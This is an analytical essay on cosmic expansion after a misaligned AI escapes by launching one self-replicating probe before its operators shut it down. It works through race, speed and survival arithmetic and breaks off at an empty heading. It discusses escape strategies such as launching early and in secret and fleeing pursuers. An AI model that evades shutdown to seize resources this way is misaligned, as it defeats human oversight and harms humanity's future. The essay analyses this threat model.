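# How much of the reachable universe one rogue interstellar launch would forfeit

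## The claim that one launch is a point of no return

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, builds copies of itself from the material there and sends the copies on to further stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce itself. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) rates self-replication as a greater challenge than high speed, but notes that every flying animal is a working example of the principle. The design is attractive because the copies make more copies, so the whole expansion need not cost more than one craft (Olson 2018, *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*).

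Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, gets one self-replicating probe out of the solar system. Suppose also that human civilization survives and later sends out its own probes. By then, humanity may have lost a great deal of the universe or almost none of it.

The reachable universe is all the matter that probes launched from Earth could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. The cosmic endowment is the same matter, considered as a resource for a civilization from Earth. A rogue launch is the departure of one working self-replicating probe that serves a misaligned AI's goals, and the rogue lineage is that probe, its descendants, and everything they build. The aligned civilization is the one from Earth that survives the launch and later expands under values its members endorse. Each side's territorial share is the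 fraction of the reachable universe that it finally holds.

### What the scenario assumes

The probe has to be able to copy itself, because otherwise it could spoil at most one planetary system out of more than a hundred billion in the Milky Way. It also has to work. Olson says in *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, that probes can be "small, cheap and fallible", because only a few need to survive the crossing and land somewhere useful. But that reasoning assumes many probes. A lone probe has no backup until it first copies itself, so a single failure on the first leg ends the rogue expansion. Any figure for the loss therefore assumes that the craft gets through, and the expected loss is that figure multiplied by the probability that it does.

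A launch creates a rival only if the launcher is misaligned. Olson doubts that an AI would make such a launch. He grants that gathering resources helps with almost any long-term goal, but he thinks that instructions confining an AI to a small region of space should be much easier to get right than instructions to make everyone happy. This is a fair point about writing the instructions, but it is weaker evidence that a system that has already departed from its makers' intentions would follow them.

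The claim depends mostly on the home civilization surviving. If the AI also takes over Earth, the launch adds nothing to the loss, because the AI can send probes whenever it likes and the people who might have used the cosmic endowment are dead or powerless. An early launch then only starts the AI's expansion sooner. The launch adds to the loss only if the AI can build a starship but cannot hold Earth, for example because its operators shut it down after the craft has left.

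Olson gives a reason to think this combination would be uncommon. A first launcher who wants to be sure of the result has to prevent every later launch from Earth, and Olson cannot imagine many "nice" ways of doing so. In his worst case, the launchers leave a "poison pill" behind for everyone else. He is writing about secretive human cults, but the incentive is the same for any launcher whose goals reward holding territory. So a surviving civilization has probably been lucky or fought off an attack, and may start its recovery from a poor position.

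Finally, the aligned civilization has to want the territory. One that stayed home for good would lose little when something else took distant galaxies. Olson finds an exception in people who want the cosmos left untouched. Staying home would not keep it that way, since anyone else may launch, so they would have to send their own probes to occupy worlds and keep others off them.

### Two things the phrase can mean

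Someone who calls a rogue launch a point of no return may mean that nobody can recall the craft, or that the launch forfeits most of the cosmic endowment. The first claim doesn't imply the second without further premises.

There is a strong case that a rogue launch could not be undone. A recall signal travels at the speed of light and would catch any probe, but a probe that serves the AI's goals would have no instruction to obey it. Catching the probe physically would take a faster ship. Once the probe has copied itself, the pursuers would also have to find every copy, and each copy may have sent out more.

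In his 2020 paper, Olson also asks whether expansion or restraint is the stable state for a civilization. Restraint requires every participant to agree to it, whereas expansion requires only "a single, isolated decision to launch one spacecraft" that is fast and can copy itself. His Aeon essay imagines that a philosophy of leaving the cosmos alone prevails on Earth for 1,000 years, then falls out of favour just long enough for somebody to release one probe, and the outcome for the cosmos is the same as if the philosophy had never existed.

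The thought experiment is a good argument that somebody will fill the universe, but it does not show who, because it compares a full universe with an empty one and has only one party launching. If two parties launch from the same planet, the same reasoning shows that the aligned civilization cannot cancel its rival's expansion, but not how much of the universe the rival gets.

The same essay contains a counterexample to forfeiture. Olson imagines one group whose probes travel at half the speed of light and a competitor whose probes are one percentage point faster. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the slower probes need 5 million years to reach it and the faster ones about 4.9 million. Olson thinks this lead of roughly 100,000 years could be enough to capture the whole galaxy, depending on how the probes disperse. If the slower group launched a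 thousand years earlier, the lead would shrink by only about 1%. The lead grows with distance, and the slower group finds every galaxy further out already full.

Olson speaks of millions of galaxies within reach of a single expansion. If a rogue lineage took the place of the slower group and kept the entire Milky Way but nothing else, its share of the territory would be less than one part in a million. That figure is simple arithmetic from Olson's count, not his own estimate. Although nobody could have called the probe back, the aligned civilization would still hold nearly everything. Losing the home galaxy would nonetheless be serious for those living in it.

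The example works only if the later probes are faster, and Olson's technical papers give a reason why they might not be. He argues that the difficulty of going faster rises steeply within a narrow range of speeds. He regards probes at a fifth of the speed of light as already practical, while light speed is impossible for anyone. Mature civilizations with plenty of energy should therefore arrive at nearly the same practical limit. If the rogue probe and the aligned fleet both fly at that limit, the fleet never overtakes the probe and reaches every galaxy later by about the time it took to respond.

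The two positions are compatible. Olson's papers are about civilizations that arise in different galaxies and have had ages to perfect their ships, whereas his essay is about rival groups on one planet within a few generations of the first launch. A probe that a misaligned AI builds in a hurry, with whatever equipment it can get, may fall well short of the limit. An AI far more advanced than human engineering might come close to it on the first attempt. A launch alone therefore does not determine forfeiture, which depends a good deal on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

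### Settlers who pass out of control

Other writers have given similar warnings about human settlement of space. In the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that some technologies could ruin a whole galaxy, and that a single settled system would be enough to unleash one. Settlement could produce hundreds of thousands of independent systems, and distance would make them hard to govern. Even if each system is unlikely to unleash such a technology, Stone argues, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty over enough systems and enough time.

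The arithmetic supports Stone's claim. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 independent systems each have a one-in-a-million chance per thousand years of setting off such a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first millennium, 63% within ten thousand years and over 99% within fifty thousand. This result holds as long as the systems are independent and the danger per system does not keep falling. Stone proposes a galactic governance system, in place before anyone leaves, which would in effect make both assumptions false.

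Under Stone's argument, a rogue launch would be the worst possible first settlement, since the new actor is hostile from the beginning. But Stone backs away from calling the launch a point of no return. He writes that a mission sent in the next couple of decades would be slow, and that later missions with better technology could probably catch up with it, even if they left many years afterwards. The settlers would also be in no rush to move on to the next star, so the latecomers could invite them to join a common government. Faster ships would gain on a rogue probe too, but a probe built to copy itself and move on would not linger at each star or respond to an invitation.

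A commenter on Stone's post recalls the political scientist Daniel Deudney, a more sceptical writer on space settlement, arguing that a self-sustaining Mars colony is the point of no return for space expansion, because it would drift away from Earth culturally and act as it pleased. The commenter adds "If I'm recalling correctly" and gives no page, so the phrase should not be attributed to Deudney. His book *Dark Skies* does support a related position. He predicts that continued expansion will one day leave Earth "reduced to a marginal player" at the mercy of its own offspring, in a sentence that Quillette's *Why We Should Go to Mars* (2023) quotes in order to attack it. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024) lists among the book's main worries that any Mars colony would eventually turn on Earth in a war that threatened civilization.

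The argument for this is political. According to *Dark Skies Book Review*, which is critical but careful, Deudney expects distance, cultural drift and genetic change to make unity between worlds harder. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, quotes him as saying that humanity's problem is its "fragmented, stratified, and violence-prone international system", which he thinks people are unlikely to govern any better in space than on Earth. His remedy, according to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, is to rule out settlement altogether, or at least for several centuries.

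Deudney's critics answer that separation need not end in war. Crawford thinks that institutions able to keep the peace on Earth could also keep it between planets, and that people need such institutions whether or not they leave. Britain and the colonies it founded were at war with each other for about eleven years in four centuries, according to the book review. These replies have some force against a prediction about human settlers on Mars, who would have reasons to trade and would never be more than about 22 minutes away by radio. They have much less force against a rogue lineage, which starts with no ties to Earth and may be light-years away before anyone responds. Deudney describes a loss of control, but neither he nor Stone estimates how much territory would be lost with it.

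### The quantities that decide the loss

Let s be the fraction of the reachable universe that the rogue lineage takes, and let w be the fraction of the remainder that the race destroys or leaves unused. The aligned civilization keeps (1 − s)(1 − w) of the reachable universe. If the rogue lineage took a tenth and the race destroyed or left unused a twentieth of the rest, the aligned civilization would keep 85.5% and lose 14.5%.

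- Reach. The reachability horizon is the greatest distance that a probe of a given speed can ever cover in an expanding universe. Olson puts it at about 16 billion light-years for probes close to the speed of light. Slower probes have a nearer horizon, so a slow rogue lineage could not take everything even if nobody opposed it.
- Speed. The speed ceiling is the highest speed at which probes survive the trip and can stop at the end of it, whatever energy is available. The gap between the rogue probes and that ceiling is the room a later fleet has for overtaking. Progress also depends on the rebuilding time, written b, which a newly arrived probe needs to build an industry able to launch further probes. Olson treats b as negligible between galaxies, where the journeys take millions of years. It counts for more between neighbouring stars.
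- Response delay, written D. This is the time from the rogue launch to the aligned civilization's first long-range launches. It includes the time to notice the launch, to repair whatever the AI did on its way out, and to agree on what to send.
- Resources. The rogue lineage begins as one craft with no industry behind it, while the aligned civilization has the matter and energy of a whole solar system. That advantage can pay for more probes or better ones, but no amount of energy raises the speed ceiling.
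- Security of claims. Defence dominance is the condition in which taking a settled place costs an attacker more than holding it costs the defender. Under defence dominance the order of arrival largely fixes the shares. Without it the early map is provisional, and a stronger latecomer can redraw it. The rogue lineage might also grow into that stronger party and come back for the home system.
- Waste. Matter and energy that go into hurried launches, extra speed, weapons or fortifications are no longer available for anything the aligned civilization values, even on territory that it wins.

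## How far the descendants of one probe could spread

The easiest case to work out is one in which the aligned civilization survives the rogue launch but never sends out probes of its own. The rogue lineage then takes everything it can reach, so its share depends on the size of the reachable universe, the speed of its probes and the survival of the first one. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, counts such an event among the possible causes of a cosmic expansion. In his example, somebody switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and without enough safeguards, and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system or galaxy.

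### The size of the reachable universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together in the Local Group, but galaxies far outside it are receding. Light that leaves Earth today will take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next as the gaps between them grow, so it will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, measured to where the galaxies are now. The region within it contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe.

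The sphere's radius also shrinks by about one light-year each year, and about three galaxies, roughly one in 5 billion of those within reach, pass permanently out of reach. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable universe out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% of light speed and light speed.

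A civilization with no rivals therefore has little reason to hurry. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. The rogue lineage could likewise spend 10,000 years building up its industry at the first star and lose only about two millionths of the total.

Ord's limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. He thinks moderate departures from this would leave a similar finite limit, and current measurements agree with the standard model to within about 10%. If the acceleration were a measurement error, there might be no limit, and an uncontested lineage could keep expanding for as long as it lasted.

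### How one probe becomes billions

Suppose each probe, on reaching a star, builds k copies of itself and sends each to an unclaimed star. After n generations, the lineage has reached 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ systems. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the Milky Way 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the reachable universe around 10²². If no probe fails, the number of generations needed to reach every star in either region follows from k and the star count.

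| Copies built by each probe | Generations to reach every star in the Milky Way | Generations to reach every star in the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 73 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

Olson calls the required number of generations "not extreme", and the table supports this. But these counts are minimums, because they assume that every copy finds an empty star. If probes travel only to neighbouring stars, those in the interior soon have no empty stars within reach, and only the outer edge of the settled region advances.

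In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas published a design for a self-replicating probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. If its descendants travelled 10 light-years per hop at a tenth of light speed, each hop would take 100 years of flight and 500 years of building, and crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years would take about 6 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an older estimate of 50 million to 1 billion years for slow ships to fill the galactic disc. If the lineage filled the disc before leaving for other galaxies, it would lose about 1% of the reachable universe if that took 50 million years, and about a fifth if it took 1 billion.

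Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the slow frontier by building one very large launching site and sending probes directly to every target. They designed the scheme for humanity and the Sun, but a rogue lineage could follow it at any star with a suitable planet. The scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space and turn half of the planet's material into collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam more power back. Each round of mining and building takes five years, and the growth is exponential, so the planet is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that captures most of a star's light.

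Fixed launchers, such as long rows of magnets that accelerate a craft along a track, then fire probes at every galaxy within range. In the version that uses the most energy, 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes leave at 80% of light speed, and the launch takes about six hours of the Sun's captured output. Each arriving probe builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations can reach every star.

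The six hours depend on a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by noting that some acorns weigh a gram and grow into something far larger using soil, air and sunlight. With Freitas's 500-tonne machine, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. At Ord's rate, that delay would still forfeit only about two millionths of the reachable universe. The replicator's weight therefore hardly affects how far the lineage can spread, though it matters a good deal for the first probe.

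Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that designers could cap the number of generations of self-replicating probes and use error-correcting codes to stop the instructions from drifting. He is answering Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that such probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, number about 10⁴⁷, and then cannibalise each other. The counts above support him, since a lineage of probes that each built two copies could stop after 37 generations and still hold every star in the galaxy. If the probes did multiply without limit, the aligned civilization would be no better off, because a consumed galaxy would be of little use to it.

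### How speed sets the reach

A probe that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light covers. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of that distance, so a probe with a top speed of 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at light speed, as Ord notes.

A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, so it must accelerate repeatedly to hold a constant speed. Distant galaxies are receding from the launch point in the direction the probe is flying, so it passes them more slowly than it passed the galaxies near home. Each time the universe doubles in scale, the probe's momentum relative to its surroundings halves. After one doubling, a probe launched at 50% of light speed would be moving at about 28%. One launched at 99% would still be moving at about 96%, because it starts with much more momentum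 for its mass.

By then the gaps between galaxies have also doubled. A slow probe crosses them at half its old speed, so it progresses at a quarter of its original rate, whereas a probe that restored its speed would progress at half its original rate. Over the whole journey, the loss of speed cuts the distance covered by nearly half for probes launched at moderate speeds.

Sandberg reports Armstrong's calculations that a probe launched at half the speed of light, with no further boosts, can reach a distance of 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). If it stops every billion years to regain its speed, it can reach 2.31 billion parsecs, and with constant boosting about 2.36 billion. The limit at light speed is about 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years, slightly less than Ord's figure because the calculation uses different measurements of the universe's expansion.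 Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the single launch brings about 2% of the maximum volume within reach, and constant boosting about 13%.

The table compares these results with the galaxy counts of Armstrong and Sandberg, whose totals are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies. The percentages are calculated here from the published distances and Ord's rule for constant speed.

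| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Bright galaxies within reach of one boost | Share of maximum volume, one boost | Share of maximum volume, repeated boosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

Repeated boosts require few resources, since at each stop the lineage has to speed up only one probe, plus enough spares to cover expected losses. Olson's probes don't need to stop. They scoop up thin gas on the way, use it as fuel and raw material, and build copies of themselves in flight. He admits that this is the most aggressive technological assumption, but says that periodic stops would work as well if they were short compared with the journeys.

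The percentages compare the lineage's reach with light's. If probes can travel at no more than 80% of light speed, the aligned civilization could also have reached only half of what light could reach. A lineage that attains that maximum speed and meets no rival, from Earth or elsewhere, therefore takes everything the aligned civilization could have had. Ord calculates that even at a constant speed close to light's, reaching half of the reachable galaxies takes 30 billion years, and reaching 90% takes 60 billion.

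### Why a slow first probe does not cap the loss

The table seems to limit the damage according to the probe's speed. If the rogue probe leaves at half the speed of light, the loss would seem to be at most 13% of the reachable universe. If it leaves at less than about 0.2% of light speed, it cannot escape the Milky Way's gravity from Earth's position, so the loss seems limited to one galaxy.

The limit holds only if the descendants fly no faster than their ancestor. The first probe needs to reach just one star with usable material, where it can build launchers that it could not have carried. Suppose it flies 10 light-years at 5% of light speed, which takes 200 years. Sandberg uses an estimate of 40 years for putting a new system's resources to use. After 240 years the lineage could start launching at 99% of light speed, and the delay would reduce its final reach by about one part in 20 million.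 The last row of the table would then apply, even though the first probe was slower than any in it.

The lineage would need to know how to build the faster ships, but it could carry that knowledge in very little mass. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, using two carbon isotopes to represent 0 and 1, could store about 5 × 10²² bits, some twenty times their figure for all the data in the human world. The AI could travel in the same gram and continue its research after arrival.

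An AI that left in a hurry, with a first probe well below the speed ceiling, could therefore improve its ships later. The first probe's speed would limit its descendants only if the probe carried a fixed design and could not devise a better one. A system capable of building a self-replicating starship seems unlikely to send such a probe unless it had to leave most of itself behind.

### What could kill a lone probe

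All of this requires the first probe to arrive. At high speed, a grain of dust hits with the force of an explosion. Let σ be the probe's cross-section, L the length of the trip and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The probe sweeps out a volume σL and should meet σLρ dangerous grains on average, so Sandberg gives the chance of meeting none as e^(−σLρ). A sender who wants at least one probe to arrive must launch about e^(σLρ) of them.

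Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same formula to their longest journeys. For probes packed into a cross-section of one square centimetre and travelling at 99% of light speed, they find that about 31 are needed for each galaxy, and they plan for 40. The number falls below two at 80% and 50% of light speed. A sender with a Dyson swarm could easily launch the extra probes, but a lone craft would have about a 3% chance of surviving the same trip at 99% of light speed.

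A lone craft has no spares, so its σLρ must be small. Distance helps, because a first hop to a nearby star is about a billion times shorter than the longest journey in the scheme. But dust is so much denser inside the galaxy than outside it that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest long-range launches might have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. Flying slowly also helps. They assume a probe that can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. A grain of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms would destroy it at 99% of light speed. By the same formula, it could survive a grain 1,200 times heavier at a tenth of light speed, and heavier grains are rarer.

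Sandberg observes that a craft is usually either very likely or very unlikely to survive a trip. If σLρ is 0.1, a single craft has a 90% chance of surviving, and if it is 5, the chance is below 1%. He expects that larger interstellar objects are too rare to matter, and that shielding could probably deal with smaller grains at moderate speeds. But the amount of large-grained interstellar dust is uncertain, so nobody can yet say whether a craft would be likely to survive a particular trip.

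The thin gas between the stars is a separate hazard, since it hits a fast probe as a beam of protons. Sandberg's formula puts the power of this radiation at 46 kilowatts per square metre at 86% of light speed and 150 kilowatts at 94%. At a tenth of light speed the figure is about 14 watts, roughly a hundredth as strong as sunlight at Earth. Radiation is therefore a minor problem for a slow first craft but a serious one for the later, faster probes.

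Braking may be the hardest part for an AI with limited equipment, because the launcher can stay at home but the probe has to carry whatever stops it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would take a total launch mass of 79 grams with an antimatter rocket, 20 kilograms with a fusion rocket and 31 tonnes with a fission rocket. The fission rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter to brake from 99% of light speed, but their equation gives it a mass only about 12 times that of its payload when braking from a tenth of light speed.

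The payload could be far heavier than 30 grams, and a heavier probe needs more fuel to brake. A probe that fails to brake flies past its target and cannot try again. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, a fission-braked probe would need a launch mass of about 6,300 tonnes at a tenth of light speed and about half a billion tonnes at half light speed. An AI might avoid much of this mass by using a magnetic sail, which slows a craft by pushing against the galaxy's magnetic field, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such devices out of their conservative estimates.

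Each of these dangers is smaller at lower speeds, and a slow start barely reduces how far the probe's descendants can eventually spread. An AI that expected no pursuit would therefore do best to send its first probe slowly to a nearby star. If it expected pursuit, the slow trip would give a faster ship more time to catch up.

Once the first probe has settled, some of its descendants can fail without ending the expansion. Ellery notes that expansion continues as long as replication outpaces failure. If each settled probe sent out two copies and each copy had a 40% chance of settling, each probe would have 0.8 successors on average and the line would eventually die out. With ten copies at the same odds, each would have four successors on average, and the chance of the line dying out after the first settlement would be under 1%. Nearly all the risk of failure would then lie in the first leg.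 If that leg also had a 40% chance of success, the expected loss in the uncontested case would be about 40% of everything reachable under the speed ceiling.

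## Whether a later, faster launch can overtake

An aligned civilization that responds to a rogue launch will send its own probes years or centuries later. These probes can reach a place first only if they fly faster than the rogue probes or the rogue lineage loses time on the way.

### The overtaking condition

Suppose the rogue probe leaves at speed v₁ and an aligned probe leaves D years later at speed v₂. Both head for a target L light-years away, and both speeds are fractions of the speed of light. The rogue probe arrives after L/v₁ years and the aligned probe after D + L/v₂ years, so the aligned probe gets there first if

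D < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

Sandberg uses the same inequality to work out when a group should delay its own launch. The bracketed term is the number of years the faster probe gains per light-year. Dividing the delay by that term gives the distance at which the faster probe catches up with the slower one.

A probe at 90% of light speed takes 1.111 years to cover a light-year, and a probe at 99% takes 1.010 years. The faster probe gains about 37 days per light-year, so it would make up a 100-year delay after 990 light-years, about 1% of the Milky Way's diameter. If both flew on to Andromeda, the later probe would arrive about 252,000 years ahead. The table gives the same calculation for other rogue speeds, with the pursuer at 99%.

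| Speed of the rogue probe | Years the pursuer gains per light-year | Distance needed to make up 100 years | Distance needed to make up 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.99 | 11 light-years | 1,100 light-years |
| 50% | 0.99 | 101 light-years | 10,100 light-years |
| 90% | 0.101 | 990 light-years | 99,000 light-years |
| 98% | 0.0103 | 9,700 light-years | 970,000 light-years |
| 98.9% | 0.00102 | 98,000 light-years | 9.8 million light-years |
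| 99% | 0 | never | never |

These distances are tiny next to the 16.5 billion light-years that light can still cover. Even a pursuer that launches 10,000 years later but travels faster by 0.1% of light speed catches up less than a thousandth of the way to that limit. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, at speeds close to light's, going faster by a billionth of light speed makes up for a year's wait. For a ship traveling at a tenth of light speed, the same gain would make up for about a century.

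The inequality treats space as static. If both probes coast, cosmic expansion helps the later one because it slows the slower probe more. A probe that starts at 90% of light speed slows to about 72% by the time the universe has doubled in scale, a much larger loss than for a probe that starts at 99%.

### When waiting brings an earlier arrival

A traveller who expects ships to improve faces the same problem even without a rival. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called it an incentive trap, in which civilizations may keep putting off a voyage because a later, faster ship could always overtake the one they send today. His "wait calculation" finds the departure date that gives the earliest arrival.

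Suppose the speed of ships doubles every h years, and the trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed. A ship that leaves after t years arrives t + τ₀/2^(t/h) years from now. Waiting one more year delays departure by a year and shortens the trip by a fraction of about (ln 2)/h. Waiting therefore brings the arrival forward as long as the trip, at the speed then available, would take more than h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. After that, waiting delays the arrival.

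Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, works through it assuming that a ship launched today would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, and that speeds double every century. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer, which is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. A crew that waited 690 years could make the trip in 100, but would arrive about ten years later. A crew that left today would arrive more than 11,000 years after both.

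Because speeds cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, let the energy given to the probe grow instead. He set the growth rate from 211 years of speed records, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1, which imply that speed doubles every 15 years. At that rate, waiting for a faster probe no longer brings an earlier arrival once a trip takes less than about 22 years. The best launch speed is about 20% of light speed for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, and 50% for a star 13.5 light-years away. For very distant targets, it approaches light speed.

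If Heller's growth rate held, nobody who waited for a faster ship could beat a rogue probe that left for Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. But the same probe would have left far too early for a trip to another galaxy, because a later, faster ship could overtake it. Kennedy wrote in a comment on Centauri Dreams that rival groups racing to colonize a world could finish last by leaving at the wrong time.

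Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate change the results dramatically. The calculation also depends on ships improving while everyone waits. Some readers of Centauri Dreams objected that engineers learn to build fast ships by first building slow ones, and a civilization recovering from an AI's attack might build neither for a long time. Another reader expected progress to speed up until the doubling time shrank to weeks. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, answers that such acceleration would not remove the incentive traps and would probably create more. Very fast progress would still shorten the period in which waiting helps, because ships would reach the speed ceiling sooner.

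Sandberg thinks rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature. The group with the most resources would then win, so he notes that a weaker group may prefer to launch early and in secret. An AI that can build one starship but cannot hold Earth is in that position. It has a motive to leave before its ship is as good as it could be, and a later fleet can overtake a ship launched that early.

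### When both sides fly at the ceiling

If v₁ and v₂ are equal, the bracket in the overtaking condition is zero, so no delay satisfies it. The side that first launches toward a target at the limit speed arrives first, and its lead in years is the same whether the target is the next star or a galaxy ten billion light-years away. Sandberg adds that a launch at the limit speed may be only a gamble that the competitor's probe fails on the way.

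A higher speed limit helps the side that starts late only up to a point. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied a civilization that begins to expand when it can already see another one spreading in the distance. Above a certain speed limit, the first mover's advantage outweighs what the latecomer gains. Olson's civilizations start far apart, whereas a rogue probe and its pursuers start from the same place, but in both cases a higher speed available to everyone also carries the leader further ahead.

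In an online forum discussion, one participant pointed out that anyone who launches slightly faster probes a few years later can beat the probes that others rushed out. Another took a different view, and their best guess was that engineers will build probes almost as fast as light before anybody has settled what to do with the cosmos. Competitors would then have to launch as soon as they could build such probes, which would probably carry values that their makers would have rejected after more thought. This participant allowed that a latecomer would still get something, but far less, because the early probes multiply exponentially.

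The reply is right that overtaking stops once speeds stop rising. The point about multiplication matters less over long distances, because a few decades of copying are a tiny part of a journey lasting millions of years. The time people need to decide on their values is a more worrying problem for the aligned civilization. For example, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every departing probe carry a superintelligent guardian to enforce a few basic rules, and accepts that this might mean delaying expansion until technology is close to mature. Such a delay loses the aligned civilization only nearby territory if the rogue ships stay well below the speed ceiling, but if they fly at the ceiling, each year of delay puts it further behind at every target.

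A permanent lead also requires the two speeds to match very closely. By the overtaking condition, a 1,000-year lead lasts to the edge of the reachable universe only if the speeds agree to within about six parts in a hundred million. Olson argues that the difficulty of going faster rises steeply, which suggests that mature ships will have similar speeds, but not that the speeds will agree to the seventh decimal place. The rogue lineage would also lose 40 years of its lead if it made one more 40-year stop than its pursuers on the way to a distant galaxy.

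These small differences could favour either side. The aligned fleet has had longer to improve its ships before leaving, but the rogue lineage can improve its own at every star where it stops. Probes that copy themselves in flight, as Olson imagines, might also upgrade themselves on the way. A rogue craft that sped up from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would keep its lead over pursuers that set out at 99.9%. When both sides travel close to light speed, the order of arrival is therefore nearly fixed at nearby galaxies but could still change at the most distant ones.

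### Settling where the other side can never follow

Overtaking matters only at places that both sides can reach. The farthest distance a lineage can reach at a constant speed is proportional to that speed. On Ord's figures, it is about 14.9 billion light-years at 90% of light speed and 16.3 billion at 99%. The shell between those distances contains about a quarter of everything the faster lineage can reach. If the rogue ships never exceeded 90%, an aligned fleet travelling at 99% would have that quarter to itself, whatever the rogue lineage's head start.

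The difference is larger for probes that get a single boost and then coast. By Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts, a fleet launched at 99% of light speed could reach more than 3.3 billion bright galaxies that a fleet launched at 80% could not.

Sandberg notes that a slower group can also escape for good if its head start in time or space is large enough, because its pursuers then reach the limit of their reachable universe before they catch up. Estimates from Ord's horizon put the required head start at roughly 1.6 billion years for a group travelling at 90% of light speed and pursued at 99%, and at about 17 million years for one travelling at 98.9%. A rogue probe with a lead of centuries therefore could not escape this way unless its speed almost equalled that of its pursuers.

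A group that expects to lose a race might still try to get away. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) concludes that competing groups in space will most likely either flee at a significant fraction of light speed or expand en masse to claim as many resources as possible, which could also prevent others from escaping. In their earlier paper, Armstrong and Sandberg describe fugitives who head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that the dominant group learns their direction too late to catch them. The fugitives need only a few probes, so they can give each one a great deal of energy.

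Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that such escapees would take much of the universe, and the geometry supports this. A probe that flies 15 billion light-years at almost the speed of light has only about 1.5 billion light-years of reach left when it lands. From there, its descendants could settle less than 0.1% of the reachable universe. To stop every escape, the dominant group would need its own probes in most of the universe first. An aligned civilization that was expanding would place probes there anyway, so a rogue AI that fled to the edge would take very little from it. An AI that wanted territory would gain more by settling nearby and multiplying.

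### How close the first rogue probe would be to the ceiling

The most important uncertainty is how close the first rogue probe would fly to the maximum achievable speed, and how soon its descendants would reach that speed. A lineage that stayed at 90% of light speed would beat a fleet launched a century later at 99% only to places within 990 light-years. A lineage traveling at the maximum speed would arrive first at nearly every target it launched toward before the aligned civilization did.

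There is little evidence about the first probe's speed. In Metaculus' *Conditional on civilization launching one or more von Neumann probes by 2200* (2022), forecasters estimated the average speed of the fastest such probe. The median was 11% of light speed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from about 2% to 33%. Only nine people had answered, and the question covers probes launched by either humans or a misaligned AI.

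Even a slow probe gives the aligned civilization only a limited time to respond. Suppose again that the probe flies ten light-years to its first star and builds there for 40 years before it can launch ships at the ceiling. At the median forecast of the probe's speed, those ships would be ready about 133 years after the rogue launch. At the lower end of the middle range they would be ready after about 610 years, and at the upper end after about 71. An aligned fleet that left at the ceiling before those ships were ready would reach most of the distant galaxies first. The deadline would be about ten years earlier for galaxies beyond the rogue base, which is ten light-years closer to them, and about ten years later for galaxies in the opposite direction. If the first probe flew at 99% of light speed, the aligned civilization would have only about 50 years.

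## What a larger stock of matter and energy buys

The faster ships win most races to distant destinations, and higher speeds take more energy. The aligned civilization would start with far more energy than the rogue probe. Sandberg calculates how much a larger stock of matter can increase speed, and when more matter stops helping. He considers rival groups of the same species, all with mature technology, so his results need adjusting before they apply to a rogue launch.

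### Turning mass into speed

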